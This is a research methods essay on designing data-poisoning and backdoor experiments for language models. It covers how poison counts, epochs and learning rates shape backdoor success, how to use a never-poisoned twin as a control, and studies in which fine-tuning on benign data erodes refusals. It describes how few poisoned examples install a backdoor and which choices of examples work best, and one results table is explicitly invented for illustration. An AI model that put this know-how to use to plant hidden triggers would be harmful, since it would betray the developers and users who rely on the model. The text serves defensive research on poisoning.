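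Two epochs would not be the right length for every experiment. At a lower learning rate, the model would take longer to fit the clean examples. With more poison, it might learn the backdoor too soon, as Wang and colleagues' models did with 500 poisoned functions. In the image experiments of *Anti-Backdoor Learning*, the models learned the poison first, so a filter that removed the examples with the highest loss early in training would mostly have discarded clean data. A defender who doesn't know which examples are poisoned can't directly check whether the filtering model has trained for the right length of time.

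The filter also works only if poisoned examples have a higher loss than clean ones. Chaudhari and colleagues altered only the reasoning in their poisoned data, leaving the questions and correct final answers unchanged. They tried to detect the poisoned examples by perplexity, which rises with the loss, but a threshold that caught 15% of them also removed 18% of the clean examples.

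## How can an experiment separate the poison's effect from the recipe's?

An experimenter can avoid favouring the attack by choosing the training recipe before adding any poison. They train on clean data at several learning rates and epoch counts, measure held-out performance on the intended task, and keep every setting a developer might reasonably have picked, such as those within one percentage point of the best.

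Attack success would also be a poor basis for choosing the recipe, because different backdoors work best at different settings, as in the sweeps in *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*. Tuning each of that paper's seven backdoors separately could mean comparing them under seven different recipes.

### A worked grid

Suppose that clean training on 5,000 examples works best with three epochs of full fine-tuning at 3 × 10⁻⁵. A grid around that recipe could combine

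- 0, 10, 30, 100 or 300 distinct poisoned examples
- 1, 3 or 10 epochs
- learning rates of 10⁻⁵, 3 × 10⁻⁵ or 10⁻⁴

With three runs per combination, the experiment takes 5 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 135 runs. Each poisoned example replaces the clean example it came from, so the dataset stays the same size. Every run has its own complete learning-rate schedule, so the one-epoch results come from separate runs rather than from checkpoints partway through a ten-epoch schedule.

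The grid must include every combination of epoch count and learning rate because the two partly substitute for each other. Training for ten epochs might change the result a great deal at a learning rate of 10⁻⁵ and not at all at 10⁻⁴, and an experimenter who varied epochs at only one rate would miss this.

For each of the nine recipes, the experimenter plots attack success against the number of poisoned examples and reads off the poison threshold. Testing only one count might not reveal differences between the recipes, because attack success could be at its ceiling, or at zero, under all nine.

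The table gives five invented sets of results at the middle learning rate. Each number is the smallest count in the grid that reaches 80% attack success.

| One epoch | Three epochs | Ten epochs | What the pattern would support |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 30 | 30 | no large effect of epochs |
| 300 | 100 | 30 | the threshold claim, with a tenfold shift |
| 100 | 30 | 30 | the threshold claim, with little gain after three epochs |
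| none, 0% at every count | 100 | 30 | the existence claim, up to 300 examples |
| 30 | 30 | 100 | the opposite of the suspicion, since long training weakens the backdoor |

The fourth pattern needs a follow-up, because a threshold of 400 poisoned examples would produce the same results. The experimenter can extend just the one-epoch runs to 1,000 poisoned examples, which is more than most attackers could place. If attack success is still zero, the existence claim holds for any realistic attacker in that setting.

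The runs without poison show how often the planted behaviour appears under each recipe anyway, which gives attack success a baseline.

Settings outside the grid can matter too. *Pick Your Poison* doubled the clean data and kept the poisoned examples fixed to test whether dilution would suppress its attacks. Attack success fell to 0% when every update used the whole dataset, but it reached as high as 71% in individual runs with the same data and ordinary small batches. An experimenter who used only full batches would have concluded that dilution defeats the attack.

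### Repetition, variety and the amount of training

In the grid, a model can get 100 exposures to poison from 100 examples seen once or from 10 examples seen ten times. In the second case, the model also makes ten times as many updates and trains ten times as long on the clean data, so comparing the two doesn't isolate whether repeating an example works as well as adding a new one.

An equal-exposure comparison avoids this by putting ten copies of each of the 10 poisoned examples into a one-epoch run. An equal-update comparison addresses a different question, which is how a developer limited to a certain amount of training should choose between repeating a small dataset and going through a large one once.

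| | Equal exposures | Equal updates |
|---|---|---|
| First run | 100 poisoned among 5,000, one epoch | 100 poisoned among 5,000, ten epochs |
| Second run | 10 poisoned with ten copies each, among 5,000, one epoch | the same 100 among 50,000, one epoch |
| Updates, batches of 32 | 157 in both | 1,570 and 1,563 |
| Exposures to poison | 100 in both | 1,000 and 100 |
| Question | Is a repeated poisoned example worth as much as a new one? | Does repeating a small dataset help the attacker more than one pass over a large one? |

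The equal-update comparison also helps explain why poisoning succeeds with more epochs. Suppose 100 poisoned examples fail in one epoch over 5,000 examples but succeed in ten. If the same 100 also succeed in one epoch over 50,000 examples, the model needed more training but not more exposures to the poison. If they fail, the ten-epoch run probably succeeded because the poison was repeated or made up a larger share of each batch. Kopiczko and colleagues used the same fixed-update design for clean reasoning data.

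Adding the copied examples at all three learning rates takes nine more runs. Adding the 50,000-example dataset at the middle rate, with all five poison counts, takes another 15 runs. The total is then 159 runs.

*Pick Your Poison* includes a small comparison at equal exposure. The researchers trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct for 50 epochs to refuse harmless requests that came with a particular date. Four copies of the best single example gave 0% attack success, while the four best individual examples together gave 49%. Both models had 200 exposures, so variety mattered a lot. A set of four built one example at a time, by testing every possible addition, reached 76%.

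However, these examples were unusually good. Random sets of four averaged only 4%, so the advantage of variety would have been hard to see with a typical set. Variety may also matter less when there is more poison, as in Clarke and colleagues' runs with clean data.

### Repeating runs and redrawing the poison

Three runs per combination are enough for a first look, but not always for a precise threshold. Lelle first located the jump in attack success with a coarse sweep, using one run at each of six poison counts, and then ran a finer sweep of every count from 15 to 24, with three runs each.

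| Poisoned examples | Mean attack success | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 18 | 46% | 14 points |
| 20 | 73% | 17 points |
| 21 | 79% | 16 points |
| 22 | 69% | 22 points |
| 23 | 92% | 2 points |
| 24 | 94% | 6 points |

The average first passed 80% at 23 examples. The dip at 22 is probably noise, because with three runs and a standard deviation of 22 points, the standard error of the mean is about 12.5 points. Results vary most near the threshold, so extra runs are most useful there. If the standard deviation across runs is 20 points, an experimenter needs about eight runs per recipe to reduce the standard error of the difference between two recipes to 10 points. More runs may be needed at high learning rates, since Souly and colleagues got noisier results on Pythia at a higher rate.

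A random seed is the number that starts a program's random choices. Lelle's seed controlled the choice of poisoned examples, the adapter's starting weights and the order of the data. Lelle attributes the variation near the threshold to the choice of examples, but the runs can't separate the effect of that choice from the effects of the other two.

That explanation is plausible, because the choice of examples can matter a lot. *Pick Your Poison* kept the model, clean data, trigger and number of poisoned examples fixed, and attack success ranged from 3% to 80% depending on which examples were used. In the smaller refusal experiment, 1,500 random sets of four examples averaged 4% success, and the best reached 39%. A method that learned to predict which sets would work found one that reached 72%.

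If one recipe gets a lucky draw of poisoned examples and another an unlucky one, the difference can look like an effect of the recipe. The experimenter should use several draws, train every recipe on the same ones, and vary the seed separately. It also helps to nest the sets, so that the set of 30 poisoned examples includes the set of 10. With several draws, the threshold for a typical random draw applies to an attacker who can't test their examples, and the threshold for the best draw found applies to one who can.

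### A control without poison

Experiments on defences need a control that goes through both training runs. In *TARE*, Xu, Xu and Zhu (2026) trained a never-poisoned twin of each poisoned image classifier, with the same recipe and seed, and applied the same defence to both models. They call the twin's loss of accuracy the "tare", after the weight of an empty container that is subtracted when weighing its contents.

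Their example comes from *BackdoorBench*, which reports how much each defence lowers clean accuracy. For most attacks, the benchmark trains the classifier for 100 epochs with a cosine schedule. For three of its sixteen attacks, WaNet, BPP and Input-Aware, it instead schedules drops in the learning rate at epochs 100, 200, 300 and 400. The attacks' original code used this schedule in runs of 600 to 1,000 epochs. The benchmark shortened the runs to 100 epochs but kept the schedule, so the learning rate never fell.

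The resulting classifiers were less accurate than they should have been. Defences based on fine-tuning then trained them for another 100 epochs on clean data. This extra training raised their accuracy, so removing the backdoor appeared to improve them.

Xu and colleagues swapped the schedules of WaNet and BadNets, changed nothing else, and ran 11 seeds for each combination. They tested fine-tuning, fine-pruning (which also removes some of the network's channels) and NAD (which also uses a second model as a teacher). The last column shows the average accuracy that the never-poisoned twins lost under these three defences.

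| Attack's recipe | Learning-rate schedule | Twin's accuracy before the defence | Cost of the defence to the twin |
|---|---|---|---|
| WaNet | never falls (original setting) | 91.50% | −1.84 points |
| WaNet | cosine | 94.18% | +0.78 points |
| BadNets | cosine (original setting) | 93.71% | +0.50 points |
| BadNets | never falls | 91.09% | −2.08 points |

The sign of the cost followed the schedule in 131 of the 132 combinations of seed and defence. On the poisoned WaNet classifiers, changing the schedule moved the average cost from −3.07 points to −0.25, which was indistinguishable from zero. So the sign reversed for the twins, but on the poisoned models the apparent gain mostly disappeared.

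The learning rate schedule also affected whether backdoors formed and whether defences could remove them. WaNet's backdoor formed in 8 of 11 runs with the original schedule and in all 11 with cosine decay. The three defences removed BadNets in all 33 cases when the learning rate had fallen during the training run that installed it, but in only 15 of 33 when the rate had not fallen.

Subtracting the twin's loss from the poisoned classifier's doesn't isolate the loss caused by removing a backdoor. On BadNets, the poisoned classifiers lost 1.01 points after fine-tuning and the twins lost 0.13, so removal seems to account for 0.88 points. But the poisoned classifiers started about 2 points below their twins, and a model that starts lower may have less to lose. With another defence, SAU, the twins lost 2.70 points and the poisoned classifiers only 1.39. Xu and colleagues therefore report the twin's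 loss next to the usual figure without using it to correct that figure.

The error also mostly doesn't change which defence appears to reduce performance least within one attack, because every defence starts from the same classifier. It matters when someone compares performance losses across attacks or claims that a defence causes none. Xu and colleagues read 48 papers that propose defences and found two whose claims of no performance loss depended on the affected results.

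Their main claims concern image classifiers, and they call their test on language models exploratory, but the control applies directly to language models. In the worked grid, the runs with no poisoned examples already serve as the twins, so an experimenter testing a defence only has to apply it to those runs too.

### The same problem in research on safety loss

Fine-tuning a chat model on harmless data can weaken its refusals. Researchers studying this have also had to work out how much of the harm comes from the data and how much from the recipe.

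In *Benign Samples Matter! Fine-tuning On Outlier Benign Samples Severely Breaks Safety*, Guan, Hu and colleagues (2025) looked for harmless examples that do unusual damage. They scored each example by the squared length of its gradient, which corresponds to |g_p|² in the one-step formula, and adjusted the score to avoid favouring very short answers. They trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on the 100 highest-scoring examples from Dolly, an open instruction dataset. Their basic recipe was five epochs at a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁵ with a batch size of 20.

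A judge model rated the answers to 330 harmful prompts from 1 (safe) to 5 (harmful). The average was 1.18 before fine-tuning, 1.21 after training on 100 random Dolly examples and 3.71 after training on the selected ones. The random set controls for the recipe. Its score shows that a short run on harmless data was not enough to cause the damage.

The size of the effect still depended on the recipe. Harm rose with the learning rate and levelled off above 5 × 10⁻⁵, so Guan and colleagues suggest that a lower rate could be a simple protection. Measuring how much of that rise came from the selected examples would require training on the random set at the same range of rates.

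They also varied the batch size from 2 to 40 and found the most harm at 10 to 20. With five epochs over 100 examples, the number of updates falls from 250 to 15 across that range, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of batch size.

A higher learning rate had the opposite effect in a second training stage, when the researchers took the model trained on the selected examples and fine-tuned it on 2,000 clinical questions. The harm score ended at 3.39 with a second-stage rate of 5 × 10⁻⁶ and at 2.78 with 2 × 10⁻⁵. A model that had only the clinical training scored 1.31.

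#### Can a cautious recipe understate the risk?

Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *DataRx*, argue that the training recipe can weaken a model's safety even when the task is ordinary. They trained adapters on three chat models with 7 or 8 billion parameters for seven such tasks, including mathematics, medical questions and translation, at learning rates of 2 × 10⁻⁵ and 2 × 10⁻⁴. The higher rate weakened safety substantially more on all three models and most tasks. It also gave better accuracy on most tasks, so a user who cared only about accuracy would tend to choose it.

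An earlier study concluded that ordinary users were unlikely to make a model harmful by accident. Zhang and colleagues suggest that it may have underestimated the risk because it used cautious learning rates and models that were already safer. Their point about learning rates is convincing, since O'Neill and colleagues found that adapters learned best at around 10⁻³, far above those rates. A researcher who picks a low rate to be realistic may therefore be testing a recipe that few users would keep.

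The starting model matters too. After task training at the higher rate, Llama 3 gave unsafe answers to 20% of harmful prompts on average and Mistral to 79%. But before any fine-tuning, Mistral already gave unsafe answers to 65.5% of prompts in one of the three benchmarks, compared with 12.75% for Llama 3.

#### Comparing models at matched capability

Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, propose choosing settings by accuracy on the intended task and only then measuring safety. They trained adapters on four models from 1 to 8 billion parameters, using five datasets and four adapter configurations, for five epochs at a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁴. After each epoch they measured safety on 1,840 harmful prompts, along with task accuracy on the four datasets that had checkable answers.

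Accuracy rose throughout training in nearly all cases. Harm generally rose in the first one or two epochs and then fell, and both 8-billion-parameter models ended close to their starting levels of harm. A study that stopped training after the first epoch would have reported more harm than a developer would get by training for accuracy.

Vishnubhotla and colleagues also compared ordinary adapters with SafeLoRA, a method that adjusts trained adapters to preserve refusals. The table shows results for Llama 8B on GSM8k, a set of school mathematics problems.

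| Version | Task accuracy | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 45.9% | 5.1% |
| Ordinary adapter, most accurate | 68.5% | 6.9% |
| SafeLoRA, safest | 49.7% | 2.5% |
| SafeLoRA, most accurate | 67.8% | 3.2% |

The safest SafeLoRA version had lost most of what the model learned from fine-tuning, so the most accurate version is a much fairer comparison. It halved the harm while losing less than a point of accuracy. But when Qwen 8B learned to answer science questions, the most accurate SafeLoRA version was 1.8 points less accurate than the ordinary adapter and gave more harmful answers, 9.7% against 5.7%.

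But choosing each method's most accurate version doesn't guarantee equal accuracy. With Llama 8B on the same science questions, the two versions differed in accuracy by more than four points. A stricter comparison would use versions with the same accuracy, or plot harm against accuracy for every setting.

A loss of capability can also distort the safety score. After training on multiple-choice questions, Qwen 4B appeared to give harmful answers 49% of the time. Many of its replies to harmful prompts were single letters, which the judge model often labelled unsafe. The model had lost the ability to answer in sentences, which is a different failure from helping with a harmful request.

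Poisoning experiments can likewise compare attack success between recipes that give equal clean accuracy. In Zhu and colleagues' film-review runs, two recipes with the same clean accuracy differed by 7 points in attack success. Matching recipes on the accuracy of models trained without poison is safer, because the poison itself can change accuracy.

### Cost, and who chooses the recipe

A full grid takes a lot of compute. The 135 runs come to about 99,000 updates, 71% of them in the ten-epoch runs. But experiments on this scale exist. *Pick Your Poison* used 1,500 fine-tuning runs of an 8-billion-parameter model for each backdoor in its main results, which was feasible because each run had only 100 or 200 clean examples. Xu and colleagues used 118 GPU-hours for a table of seven attacks and eight defences on small image models.

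Several shortcuts reduce the amount of training needed. The experimenter can find the rough threshold with single runs and repeat only the counts around it, as Lelle did. The 27 runs without poison can be reused for every backdoor tested on the same dataset. Xu and colleagues found that, for four of their defences, a separately trained clean model could replace the exact twin with an average error of 0.12 to 0.68 points.

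A smaller model saves more, but the number of poisoned examples it needs may not apply to a larger one. In Lelle's experiments, a model with 1.5 billion parameters needed 23 poisoned examples for a reliable backdoor, and one with 7 billion needed 15 or fewer. With 25 poisoned examples, cutting the adapter's rank from 16 to 8 lowered attack success from 100% to 53%. A small model is more useful for testing whether a recipe matters than for estimating how many examples an attacker would need.

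The main reason not to tune the victim's training recipe in the attacker's favor is that attackers usually don't choose it. In Lelle's threat model, however, the attacker trains an adapter and publishes it for others to download, and so controls the data, the learning rate and the number of epochs. In that case, the realistic recipe to test is the one that makes the backdoor strongest.

A worst-case recipe can also be informative when the attacker controls only the data. A developer may not know which of several reasonable recipes is safest, and would want to know the smallest number of poisoned examples that could be enough under any of them. The experimenter can report that number alongside the threshold for the recipe that worked best on clean data, and label each clearly. The experimenter should choose the worst case only from recipes that a developer would keep, which rules out those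 that leave the model too poor to use for its intended task.

A backdoor installed by a deliberately strong training run is a demanding test for a defence. A defence that removes it will probably also work against weaker backdoors. If the defence fails, the experimenter still has to try it on a backdoor from an ordinary recipe before concluding that it would fail in practice.
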